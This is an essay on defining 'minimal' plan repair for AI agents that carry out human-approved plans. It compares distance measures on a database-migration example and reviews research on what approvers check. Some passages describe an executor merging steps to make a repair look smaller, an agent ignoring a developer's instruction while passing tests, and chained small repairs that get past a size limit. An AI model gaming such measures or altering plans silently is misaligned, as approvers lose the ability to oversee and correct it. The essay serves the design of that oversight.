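# Choosing the distance measure that defines a minimal plan repair

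## What a minimal repair is, and the plan used as an example

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action in advance. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It breaks when the world differs from what the planner assumed. A repair is a replacement plan that works in the actual situation, and a minimal repair is the one that differs least from the old plan.

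Minimal repair matters most when a person accepted the plan before execution began. That person, the approver, is responsible for the plan. The executor, an AI system, carries out the plan and proposes a repair when it breaks. An organisation may not want the executor to stop and wait at every obstacle or to improvise freely, so allowing it to make the smallest change that works seems like a sensible compromise.

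Safety tools for AI agents rarely repair plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents built on large language models (LLMs), covers one enforcement system, Agent-C, that swaps a forbidden tool call for a permitted one. The others block the action, log it and carry on, or abort the task. The survey lists repair among the open problems and describes it as changing a failing plan "minimally" until the plan is valid again. Whether a change is minimal depends on the unit used to measure it, and there are several to choose from. Repair methods also work on formal plans, while LLM agents write theirs in ordinary language, so an agent's plan must first be translated into the formal vocabulary, which is fortunately small.

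### Facts, actions and causal links

A fact is a statement that is true or false of the world, for instance "the service is running". A state is the set of facts true at one moment, and a fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, write the state that results from running action *a* in state *s* as

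(*s* − DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*)

An action produces a new state by removing from the old state the facts it makes false and adding the facts it makes true. All other facts stay the same.

Goals are the facts that must be true at the end of a plan. They usually describe only part of the final state, and any plan that achieves them counts as a solution, whatever the rest of that state is. Pozanco and colleagues point out that this test doesn't account for how many other facts the plan changes between start and finish.

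Now take an agent that has to move a company's database to a new server. The approver accepted these six actions:

| Step | Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back up to vault A | space in vault A | backup exists | – |
| 2 | Stop the service | service running | service stopped | service running |
| 3 | Copy the data | service stopped | data on new server | – |
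| 4 | Test the copy | data on new server | copy tested | – |
| 5 | Switch traffic | backup exists; copy tested | traffic on new server | – |
| 6 | Restart the service | traffic on new server | service running | service stopped |

The goals are to have traffic on the new server and the service running. The service is already running at the start, so the plan undoes one of its goals when it stops the service at step 2, and restores it at step 6. Step 2 also shows how the formula updates the state. After the backup, the state includes "service running" and "backup exists". Stopping the service removes "service running", adds "service stopped", and leaves "backup exists" unchanged.

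The backup and the test are in the plan because switching traffic needs them, not because either is a goal. A causal link records this kind of reason as a triple: the action that makes a fact true, the fact, and the later action that needs it. The link for the backup is (back up to vault A, backup exists, switch traffic). Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, call the two actions the producer and the consumer.

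A link also rules out some actions. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024), any action that falls between the producer and the consumer and resets the fact violates the link. So the executor may not, for example, delete the backup after the test to save space. The textbook also represents the starting state as a dummy first action that needs nothing, and the goals as a dummy last action that has no effects, so links can connect steps to the starting state and the goals. The link (start, space in vault A, back up to vault A) shows that step 1 relies on the assumption that vault A has space, and (restart the service, service running, goal) shows that step 6 achieves the goal of having the service running.

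The assumption about vault A turns out to be false, because the vault is full of old logs. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two ways a plan can fail: the observed state differs from the expected one, or the goals change. Here only the state differs. The simplest procedure that Ghallab and colleagues give for running a plan observes the current state, takes the next action from the list, and reports failure if that action's preconditions do not hold. On the database plan, it reports failure at step 1. No action has been carried out yet, so there is no half-finished work to account for, and one can compare whole plans.

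### The definition and its missing part

Call the approved plan *P*, and let *W* be the set of all plans that work now. A plan works if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, counting from the state the executor actually finds, and if the goals hold at the end. Let *D*(*P*, *X*) be a number that measures how far a plan *X* lies from *P*, with zero for *P* itself. A minimal repair is then a plan *R* in *W* such that

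*D*(*P*, *R*) ≤ *D*(*P*, *X*) for every plan *X* in *W*.

Saetti and Scala (2022) state this definition in one line in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same formula in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* for accepted travel itineraries disrupted by a cancelled flight or an unavailable hotel.

The formula chooses only among plans that work, so a plan outside *W* is not a candidate, however much of *P* it keeps. Yuan and colleagues say explicitly that keeping accepted bookings does not make up for an itinerary that fails. If *W* is empty, there is no minimal repair. They treat that as a finding, distinct from the agent failing to find a repair that may exist. An executor that confuses the two could tell an approver that a job is impossible when the executor only ran out of time. If several plans tie for closest, the formula allows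 any of them.

The formula doesn't specify *D*, and until *D* is chosen, the definition excludes no working plan. Any working plan, however strange, is a minimal repair if *D* is 0 for that plan and for *P*, and 1 for every other plan. If *D* is 0 everywhere, every working plan is minimal, so the executor may as well plan from scratch. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, describe the field similarly, treating the old plan as a source of constraints on the new one. Planning from scratch takes no constraints from the old plan, and the other approaches differ in which constraints they take.

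Any reasonable *D* will probably do for distinguishing repairs that differ greatly. Yuan and colleagues compared a program that replans from scratch with one that reuses the structure of the accepted itinerary. On the 346 disrupted itineraries that both programs repaired, replanning made 6.8 edits on average and reuse made 1.0, a difference that would show up under most sensible measures. Repairs that each change only a little are harder to compare, because the details of how changes are counted begin to matter.

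Two papers that share the formula differ on those details. Suppose the executor replaces the only museum visit on a traveller's Tuesday with a visit to a different museum. Saetti and Scala add the number of actions removed to the number added, which gives 2 if each visit is one action. Yuan and colleagues take, for each day, the larger of the number of attractions removed and the number added, which gives 1. This difference can change how repairs rank. Keeping the old museum and adding a second one gives 1 under both rules, so it counts as a smaller change than the swap under Saetti and Scala's rule but ties with it under the other.

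Results can differ much more when two measures use different features of a plan. Abdelwahed and colleagues compared two fifteen-step delivery plans that are identical except that one uses truck 0 and the other uses truck 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the pair scored 0.25 for shared actions and 0.79 for the states the plans pass through. The action score is low because nine of the fifteen steps name the truck and so count as different actions, which leaves only 6 of the 24 distinct actions in both plans. Which score better reflects how similar the plans are depends on whether it matters which truck makes the delivery.

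Making one distance small does not reliably make another small. Talamadupula and colleagues tested this on simulated warehouse problems with packages, forklifts and tow-trucks. The method that kept the new plan's actions closest to the old ones generally broke the most commitments, meaning things other agents were counting on because of the old plan.

Four families of *D* are in play for the database plan:

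- Action distance counts the actions that differ between the two plans, as a number or as a share.
- Causal-link distance is the share of causal links that the two plans do not have in common.
- Trajectory distance measures the difference between the sequences of states that the two plans pass through.
- Outcome distance measures the difference between the final states, or the results, that the two plans are expected to produce.

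Abdelwahed and colleagues trace the measures based on actions, states and causal links to a 2007 paper by Srivastava and colleagues, who wanted to find plans that are far apart so that a user would have real alternatives. Plan repair uses the same measures to find plans that are close to the original. The measures also require different information. Nguyen, Do and colleagues note in *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) that comparing actions requires no knowledge of the problem, whereas comparing states requires a simulator of what each action does, and comparing causal links requires a model of the domain. Needing a simulator or a domain model may be a real drawback for an LLM agent whose plan is a paragraph of English.

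The planning literature also uses "minimal" in other senses, which are easy to confuse. For Ghallab and colleagues, a solution is minimal if no part of it would be a solution on its own. This rules out unnecessary steps but involves no comparison with an earlier plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) describes SHOPFixer, a repair program for hierarchical plans, in which large tasks break down into smaller ones. SHOPFixer uses causal links to find the minimal part of the task tree that it has to redo. Limiting the repair to that part does not by itself determine how far the finished repair will be from the approved plan.

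### Three ways round a full vault

In this example, *W* consists of only the three repairs the executor can choose from, each named in capitals.

| Repair | New action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE | Delete the old logs in vault A | – | space in vault A | logs kept | steps 1 to 6 |
| OUTSIDE | Back up to an outside company's vault | account with that company | backup exists; data held by an outside company | – | steps 2 to 6 |
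| SPLIT | Back up the first half to vault B | – | first half saved | – | the second half backup |
| SPLIT | Back up the second half to vault C | first half saved | backup exists | – | steps 2 to 6 |

The company owns vaults B and C, as well as vault A. The example assumes that B and C have room and that the executor is technically able to delete logs, so neither condition is listed as a precondition. The account with the outside company already exists. All three repairs reach both goals and none has an unnecessary step, so the padding test does not distinguish between them. OUTSIDE has six actions and the other two have seven, but length alone is not enough to choose a repair, since a short plan can be far from the approved one.

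For the measures that compare states, six facts count:

- logs kept
- data held by an outside company
- backup exists
- service running
- data on new server
- traffic on new server

At the start, the logs are there and the service is running, and the other four facts are false. If vault A had had room, the approved plan would have ended with every fact true except "data held by an outside company". Facts such as "copy tested" and "first half saved" help determine whether a plan can run, but the state measures leave them out. The first two facts on the list are included for a different reason from the rest. They are not goals, and no action in the approved plan needs or changes them. Because the approved plan left them alone, the approver may never have considered them.

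PURGE keeps every step that the approver accepted, in the same order, but it also destroys records that the plan never mentioned, and nothing in the example restores them. OUTSIDE replaces one backup with another and gives a copy of the company's data to an outside party. SPLIT keeps the logs and keeps the data inside the company, but its backup is clumsier because restoring the database requires both vaults.

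A repair program can fix the choice of distance measure without anyone noticing that there was a choice. In their textbook, Ghallab and colleagues give a short repair algorithm, Incremental-Repair, that tries to keep the longest possible tail of the old plan. It first looks for actions to put in front of the whole remaining plan. If it finds none, it drops the first step and tries again. On the database plan, it would find that deleting the old logs makes all six steps work, and return PURGE without ever considering OUTSIDE or SPLIT. Ghallab and colleagues say that the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best repair, but an organisation that installed it would in effect be adopting the number of steps lost from the front of the plan as its *D*.

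Which of the three repairs is smallest depends on which of the four families of measures is used. People value stable plans for more than one reason, and a measure that suits an approver who checked each step may be a poor choice for one who cared mainly about where the data would end up.

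## Finding out what the approver checked and relied on

Anyone choosing *D* for the database plan should begin by asking the approver what they based their approval on. Two people can approve the same six-step plan for different reasons. One may read and agree with each step, while the other skims the list and agrees because the service will be running on the new server by morning. A repair that changes one step may matter a great deal to the first person and not at all to the second.

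An approval can rest on five things, and each suggests a question for the approver.

| Basis | Question | Possible answer | Measure that registers a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed steps | Would another step that did the same job be acceptable? | "No, our security team has vetted vault A" | Action distance |
| The reasons for the steps | Which steps are there because a later one needs them? | "The backup, in case the switch goes wrong" | Causal-link distance |
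| Conditions along the way | What has to hold the whole time? | "The service is never down for long" | Trajectory distance |
| The result | What has to be true at the end, including things the plan doesn't touch? | "The service is running on the new server" | Outcome distance |
| What others will now do | Who knows about the plan, and what are they doing because of it? | "Support has announced an outage for Saturday night" | Count of broken commitments |

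Steps and reasons are easy to confuse, because an approver who names a step may only want what the step provides. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent, Magentic-UI, whose users can edit its plan before it starts. Someone buying museum tickets can tell it to use the museums' own websites and avoid third-party sellers. If tickets from either source would get the visitor in, the edit makes sense only for someone who cares who the seller is. Likewise, an approver who wants vault A because the security team has vetted it relies on the step. One who only wants some backup before the switch relies on the reason, and could accept the outside vault or two half backups.

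Some answers don't help to choose between the repairs. PURGE, OUTSIDE and SPLIT all finish the backup before the service stops, so an approver who cared only about downtime would have no reason to prefer one over another.

### Why stay close to the approved plan?

Planning papers give several arguments for plan stability, which is their term for how little a new plan differs from the old one. They often list these arguments together, as if all of them supported the same distance measure.

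Fox and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2006, argued partly from the mental load on people who observe the planned activity. Which changes an observer notices depends on what they are watching. An operator following a checklist notices a different action, while one watching a status screen notices that the service has gone down at an unexpected time and may never learn which vault holds the backup. So this argument supports trajectory distance at least as well as action distance, even though Fox and colleagues counted actions.

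In *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, van der Krogt and de Weerdt (2005) argue that changing a whole plan can be costly because of bookings and commitments to others that rest on the original. By this argument, a repair that changes nine actions and keeps the hotel booking can be better than one that changes a single action and cancels it. They add that a user might accept a repaired plan more easily than one made from scratch, since the repaired plan resembles the original. This second argument is about how alike the plans look to the user, so it favours comparing the listed steps. It is only a conjecture, since their experiments compared the speed of repair programs with planning from scratch and did not test what users accept.

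A third argument is that the less a plan changes, the less people and machines have to check again. In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues (2013) use the term *reverification complexity* for the effort of comparing the old plan with a candidate new one "with respect to execution in the world". Their example is a planetary rover, whose changed plan has to satisfy the mission controllers on Earth and pass mechanical and electrical checks on board, with few opportunities for the two sides to communicate. To reduce this effort, the paper proposes minimising either the number of differing actions or the number of differing causal links. The second measure suits a checker who wants to know whether each step will still have what it needs.

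The same paper distinguishes this effort from commitments to others. If the rover Spirit depends on the rover Opportunity to send its results home, Opportunity's new plan has to respect that arrangement. A traveller who flies from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stop in Las Vegas, where a friend has arranged to meet them, is committed to the meeting, not the flights. Keeping the new plan similar may happen to preserve such commitments, but Talamadupula and colleagues argue that this fails once the plan has to change significantly, so they treat each commitment as a goal with its own reward or penalty. The warehouse tests that some of them published a year later are consistent with this.

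The effort of rechecking a plan isn't proportional to the number of changed lines, either. PURGE adds one line above six familiar ones, so it is quick to read. But checking it against the world means finding out whether anybody needs the old logs, which could take a day of asking around.

The reviewer may also doubt that the rest of the plan is unchanged. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them at one company. Some felt they had to review all the code again after every fix, because the agent might have altered something elsewhere. A small change saves them no effort unless something shows that the other parts are the same. An organisation that wants minimal repair to save checking time therefore needs a reliable comparison of the original and repaired plans as well as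 a good *D*.

### What approvers check and what they take on trust

What an approver checks and what they rely on overlap only in part. An approver may have read the backup step closely but not mind if it changes, and may depend on logs they never thought about because the plan didn't mention them. A measure built only from what the approver read would protect the backup step and miss the logs.

Approvers can leave much of a plan unchecked. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write for them. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. One of the ten spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line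 by line. The number of changed steps would be a poor guide to what that person would object to, because their approval rested on the result and on a chance to inspect it.

The practitioners relied on some information that was not in the plan. They often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network constraint documented deep inside another team's wiki. Another mentioned constraints that existed only in someone's head.

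Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on a more basic assumption, that the agent does what its plan lists. They checked the plan instead of the work. One said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does". Any silent repair, however small, is bad for an approver like this, because the plan they checked no longer describes what is happening. If the executor reports the repair as a new plan, the approver can keep working the same way.

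People who evaluate a plan may still not evaluate it well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people were given six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight, with an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plan and the rest could not. About half of each group could step in during execution. Three tasks started with a correct plan and three with a flawed one.

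Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted any other. On tasks that began with a correct plan, 75% to 97% of participants were calibrated, depending on the task and the group. On tasks that began with a flawed plan, 3% to 27% were. Most participants trusted the plan they had, whether or not it was correct. Being able to edit the plan did not improve calibration on any task, and it made calibration worse on the alarm-setting task.

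For example, one of the flawed plans put two currency transactions into a single step. The assistant turned each step into one action, so it left out one of the transactions. No run came out right when participants could not edit the plan, and 10% to 13% did when they could. The plan's wording covered everything the user had asked for, but the flaw was in how the assistant would turn that wording into actions. The study's tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step, yet most participants who could edit the plan did not repair it. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, and current models write better plans. But the result is mainly about readers, and there is little reason to think they have become better at spotting a plausible plan that is wrong.

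Asking approvers whether they check carefully won't establish what they checked. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Whether developers say they review code carefully is therefore a poor guide to how closely they review an agent's actions. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. These self-reports can't show that the comparisons caused the extra care, but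 they fit the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to look at.

### Approvers see a description

The formulas compare plans made of actions, preconditions and effects. An approver, however, sees a text or diagram whose designer decided how much of the plan to show. *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices* (2016) separates a plan's inherent complexity from the complexity its presentation adds. Its four experiments varied interactivity, grouping, layout and emphasis. Highlighting the borders of steps improved performance on the main task, but the effect appeared only once the analysis controlled for differences in people's working memory. The same presentation of a plan may therefore work better for one approver than for another.

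Grouping matters most for plan repair, because it can remove the detail that a repair changes. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning mode for an Excel agent. They told the agent to write at most seven steps of one sentence each and to leave out low-level details, which keeps a plan easy to read and edit. A similar summary of the database plan might begin "Back up the database", with no mention of a vault. OUTSIDE and SPLIT would leave that summary unchanged, and PURGE would add a line to it. In the full list of six actions, OUTSIDE replaces one action and SPLIT replaces one with two.

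The summary is a fair guide to what the approver evaluated, but the full plan and its effects are a safer guide to what they relied on. The summary may be all the approver agreed to, but people who approve a summary leave more to trust. For example, an approver who reads "Back up the database" in a company that has always kept its own backups will assume that this backup will stay inside the company too.

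Myers (2006), in *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, proposed describing plans in terms that mean something in the domain, to avoid presenting readers with differences in plan syntax whose importance is unclear to them. A "domain metatheory" specifies the important properties of the tasks, the things involved and the planning methods. A program can use those properties to summarise one plan, compare two or analyse a whole collection.

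Someone would first have to decide which properties of the database plan matter. Suppose they list who holds each copy of the data, whether a step can be undone, and how many vaults a restoration needs. A comparison with the approved plan would then show that PURGE destroys records permanently, OUTSIDE gives another company a copy, and SPLIT makes a restoration depend on two vaults. An approver can respond to those three differences far more easily than to a count of differing actions.

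Myers applied the framework in one complex domain and reports that it made plans easier to understand. Its weakness is that it can compare plans only on properties that someone has listed. If nobody had listed whether a step can be undone, PURGE might look like the approved plan with some minor cleanup at the start. The framework moves the choice of what to count from the distance formula to the vocabulary of properties, where a non-specialist can at least read it and object.

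### A record to fill in at approval time

The best time to ask approvers what they checked and relied on is when they approve the plan, before it has broken and someone has proposed a tempting repair. The record has to be short because closer review takes time. Felder and colleagues measured how much with Waypoint, a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria so that the reviewer can comment on each one. Sixteen developers planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it.

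Developers spent most of the extra time asking for tests or other evidence, where requests rose from 6 to 20, and correcting what the software should do, where requests rose from 7 to 15. Requests about how the agent should build the software barely changed, from 7 to 6. The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans and traced 51 of the developers' requests into the finished work. Of those, 22 were about the software's behaviour, 18 were about tests or evidence, and 11 were about how to build it.

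The record still needs to include those 11. One developer wanted to avoid editing 83 places in the code one by one, so the accepted plan introduced a shared module. The agent created the module but connected it to only one place and edited the others individually, across 34 files. Its implementation passed every test of the required behaviour, as did all the others. An outcome distance based on those tests would be zero, even though the agent ignored what the developer asked for.

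Facts that the plan doesn't change also need a line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people judge an agent's action partly by whether it matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. It recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keeping limits in place when the agent changes its plan. In the database example, the executor can delete logs, but nobody asked it to. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a way to enforce such limits for agents that operate ordinary applications. A verifier rereads the application's state and checks that the agent reached its target and did not interfere with a list of protected facts. The approver is the obvious person to supply that list.

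Three lines are enough to cover the five bases:

- **Facts that must not change.** Each entry says whether the fact matters throughout or only at the end, which separates conditions along the way from the result.
- **Steps that matter in themselves.** If a step matters only for what it provides, the entry gives that reason instead.
- **People told.** The entry names them and says what they are doing because of the plan.

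Each entry is also marked "checked" or "assumed", depending on whether the approver looked into it. The executor can draft the first line by listing the things it has permission to alter that the plan leaves unchanged. Without that prompt, an approver is unlikely to think of the logs.

Some evidence suggests that questions at this stage are useful. Kumar and colleagues compared their planning mode with an ordinary agent in a study of 24 people. The planning mode drew out requirements through clarifying questions, while people using the ordinary agent added them through later corrections. The finished spreadsheets were not notably different, so the gain was in the process. When a user skipped a question, the planning agent did not repeat it, but made an assumption where it needed an answer and showed it in the plan. An approval record can treat skipped questions the same way and mark the entry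 "assumed".

Suppose either of two people might have approved the database plan. The audit approver needs the old logs for an audit next month. A contract requires the in-house approver to keep customer data inside the company.

| Line | Audit approver | In-house approver |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that must not change | The logs still exist at the end (assumed) | No outside company holds the data at any time (checked) |
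| Steps that matter in themselves | None; the switch needs a backup, and any backup will do | None; the switch needs a backup, in any vault the company owns |
| People told | The auditors, who have scheduled a week to read the logs | The customers, who send their data because the contract keeps it in-house |

The audit approver never looked into the logs, because nothing in the plan concerned them. The in-house approver read step 1 and confirmed that vault A belongs to the company. The auditors would not mind if the logs disappeared for an hour and came back, but the contract with the customers is broken as soon as an outside company holds a copy, even if that company deletes it an hour later. A measure that compares only final states could therefore protect what the audit approver relied on but miss a breach of what the in-house approver relied on.

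PURGE conflicts with the audit approver's record, and OUTSIDE conflicts with the in-house approver's. SPLIT conflicts with neither. This leaves each approver with two repairs, which the record does not rank. For example, nothing in the audit approver's entries favours SPLIT over OUTSIDE, so that choice depends on *D*.

The in-house approver's record also has a gap, since it does not mention the logs. The approver may have no use for them, or the question may never have come up, and PURGE would delete them permanently. Asking midway may save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's actions at intermediate points, and not only at the end, cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. But not everyone wants to be asked about every departure from the plan. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed,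 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested wanted it to check in when it left the original plan, against 34% of the others. It is better to interrupt the approver because the record has a gap about something irreversible than merely because a step has changed.

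## Counting changed actions

Action distance compares two plans as lists of steps, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they talk about a small change. The version that Fox and colleagues used adds the number of approved actions that the new plan drops to the number of actions that are new:

*D*(*P*, *R*) = |*P* \ *R*| + |*R* \ *P*|

Here *P* \ *R* means the actions in *P* that are not in *R*, and the bars mean the number of them.

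PURGE keeps all six approved steps and adds one, the deletion of the old logs, so its distance is 0 + 1 = 1. OUTSIDE leaves out the backup to vault A and adds a backup to the outside company's vault, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. SPLIT leaves out the same backup and adds two half backups, which gives 1 + 2 = 3. PURGE is therefore the smallest repair by this count, even though it permanently destroys the logs.

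Several refinements of the count might change that result, including one for repeated actions. A program that treats each plan as a set ignores repeats, so a repair that pays the same invoice twice is at distance 0 from a plan that pays it once. Saetti and Scala count copies instead, so an action that occurs *m* times in one plan and *l* times in the other adds the difference between *m* and *l* to the distance. None of the database plans repeats an action, so their scores stay at 1, 2 and 3.

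Another refinement, the Jaccard distance, divides the number of differing actions by the number of distinct actions that appear in either plan, which allows comparison between plans of different lengths. PURGE and the approved plan contain seven distinct actions between them and differ in one, so their distance is 1/7. OUTSIDE scores 2/7 and SPLIT scores 3/8.

Dividing penalizes an added step less than a dropped one, because each added step also makes the divisor larger. A repair that drops three of the six approved steps and adds nothing scores 3/6, or 0.5. A repair that keeps all six and adds five new ones scores 5/11, or 0.455. The plain count reverses this ranking, scoring the first repair 3 and the second 5. An approver who worries about what the executor might do beyond the plan has reason to prefer the plain count.

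A third refinement accounts for the order of steps. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, borrow the method that programmers' "diff" tools use to compare two versions of a file. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Steps outside that list count as missing or extra. In Patrón and Birch's example, the old plan is A, B, C, D and the new one is Y, A, C, Z. The longest common subsequence is A, C, so B and D are missing, Y and Z are extra, and the difference is 4. They then divide by the plans' combined length, which gives 4/8, or 0.5.

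| Repair | Steps dropped | Steps added | Count | Jaccard distance | Ordered count, divided by summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| OUTSIDE | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.167 |
| SPLIT | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.231 |

PURGE ranks first and SPLIT last in all three versions. After the audit approver's record rules out PURGE, OUTSIDE still ranks above SPLIT, so a copy of the company's data goes to another company. After the in-house approver's record rules out OUTSIDE, PURGE still ranks first, so the logs are lost. In both cases, the top-ranked repair has a side effect that the record applied doesn't cover, and SPLIT, which fits both records, is never chosen.

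Separate columns for dropped and added steps are useful because an approver who vetted every step of the original plan has not vetted the added ones. For that approver, the number of added steps may matter more than the total. PURGE and OUTSIDE add the same number of steps. A measure that counts only dropped steps gives PURGE a distance of 0, the same as an unchanged plan.

### Order, wording and weight

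The plain count ignores order. In Patrón and Birch's smallest example, B, A replaces the plan A, B. Both plans contain the same actions, so the plain count is 0. Their longest common subsequence has one action, which leaves one missing and one extra, so the ordered score is 2/4, or 0.5.

Reordering actions can matter a good deal. Suppose vault A had had room and the executor had moved the backup from before the service stopped to just after. The plan would still work, and its plain distance from the approved plan would be 0, but the service would be down for as long as the backup takes. The ordered distance would be 2/12, or 0.167, the same as for OUTSIDE. However, the ordered distance doesn't distinguish harmful reorderings from harmless ones, so sending two unrelated emails in the opposite order would add just as much to it.

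The count also depends on how finely someone divides the plan into steps, even when the division doesn't change what happens to the database and the logs. If SPLIT listed its two half backups as one action, "Back up half to vault B and half to vault C", its count would fall from 3 to 2 and tie with OUTSIDE. If OUTSIDE listed logging in, encrypting the data and uploading it as separate actions, its count would rise from 2 to 4 and make it the largest repair. If PURGE deleted forty log files one at a time, its count would be 40.

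An executor that both proposes the repair and writes its steps could make the repair look smaller by merging steps, even without intending to mislead. An organisation that uses action distance should therefore fix the list of permitted actions before approval and require each repair to use that list.

PURGE scores well because action distance wrongly gives every action equal weight. Each added action adds 1 to the distance, whether it sends a colleague a reminder or erases records that nobody can recover. In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) similarly object that action distance treats a small change, such as driving truck 2 along a route instead of truck 1, as just as large as taking a vaporetto (a Venetian water bus) somewhere else.

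They propose normalised compression distance instead. It uses an ordinary file compressor, which saves space by storing repeated text only once. Let *C*(*x*) be the compressed size of a plan's text, and *C*(*xy*) the compressed size of two plans' texts joined together. The standard definition is

NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

If the plans are nearly identical, the joined text compresses to little more than the size of one compressed plan, and the distance is close to 0. If they have nothing in common, it compresses to about the size of both compressed plans together, and the distance is close to 1. Swapping truck 1 for truck 2 changes one character in a line, so the compressor can still treat most of the line as a repeat. The method also detects some changes in order because it processes the text as a sequence.

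On one benchmark, Goldman and colleagues found that action distance varied much more from problem to problem than compression distance, and they dropped action distance for the rest of their tests. That is reasonable for comparing planning programs over hundreds of long plans, but compression distance suits an approval rule less well. On six short lines, the compressor's fixed overhead makes up a large part of every compressed size, so scores for the three repairs would depend partly on the choice of compressor. They would also depend on spelling, since "Back up to vault A" and "Back up to vault B" are almost the same text even if vault B belongs to a competitor. Few approvers could check a compression score by hand, whereas anyone can count missing and added steps.

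Weights deal with the problem more directly. Suppose an action that destroys records or gives data to another company has a weight of 10, and every other change still has a weight of 1. PURGE then scores 10, OUTSIDE scores 1 + 10 = 11, and SPLIT scores 3 and becomes the minimal repair. But whoever sets the weights must know what each action does, so weighting loses the main attraction of action distance, which is that it works without such knowledge. The weights must also cover actions that nobody expected the executor to use.

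### What dividing by length does

Patrón and Birch say that their score satisfies the properties of a distance function. One of those is the triangle inequality, which says that going from one plan to another by way of a third can't be shorter than going directly:

*D*(*X*, *Z*) ≤ *D*(*X*, *Y*) + *D*(*Y*, *Z*)

Dividing the number of actions added or removed by the summed lengths of the two plans breaks the triangle inequality. For example, the distance between a plan with only action 1 and a plan with only action 2 is 1. Each is at distance 1/3 from the plan (1, 2), so the distances through that plan add up to only 2/3.

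| Pair | Missing plus extra | Summed lengths | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) and (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1) and (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 2) and (2) | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

The direct distance is 1, but the distances to and from (1, 2) add up to only 2/3. Including a comparison of final states, as Patrón and Birch's full score does, doesn't help if all three plans end in the same state.

The failure matters if an organisation limits the size of each repair. Suppose action 1 is a backup to vault A, action 2 is a backup to an outside vault, and the limit is 0.4. The executor may first add the outside backup to the plan, at a distance of 1/3, and later remove the backup to vault A, again at 1/3. Both repairs are within the limit, but the resulting plan has nothing in common with the approved one. With a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, two repairs of at most 0.4 each can't move the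 plan further than 0.8. That is still a large change, which is one reason to measure every repair from the approved plan and not from the previous repair.

The plain count, the undivided ordered count and the Jaccard distance all obey the triangle inequality. For the three small plans, the direct Jaccard distance is 1 and the two distances through the intermediate plan are 1/2 each, so their sum equals the direct distance. Anyone who wants a proportion rather than a count can use Jaccard.

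A limit set as a share of the plan also allows more changes as plans get longer. With Patrón and Birch's divisor, a limit of 0.1 lets the executor add one step to a six-step plan, but thirteen steps to a sixty-step plan. Deleting the logs scores 0.077 in the database plan but would score 0.008 in a sixty-step plan, even though the same logs would be lost. A fixed number of changed actions is therefore a safer limit, although a long plan will reach it sooner.

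### Computing a guaranteed minimum

With only three candidates, scoring each one is enough to find the minimal repair. In practice, *W*, the set of plans that work now, may be far too large to list. Many repair programs change the old plan until it works. The result is often close to the original, but a closer plan may exist.

Saetti and Scala get that assurance from a method called Resa. It rewrites the repair problem as an ordinary planning problem in which actions have costs, so that the cheapest plan is also the closest one. The costs work as follows:

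- Using an action from the old plan is free, up to the number of times the old plan contains it.
- Any other action costs 1, including an extra repeat of an old one.
- After building the new plan, the program must account for every old action that it didn't use, and pays 1 for each.

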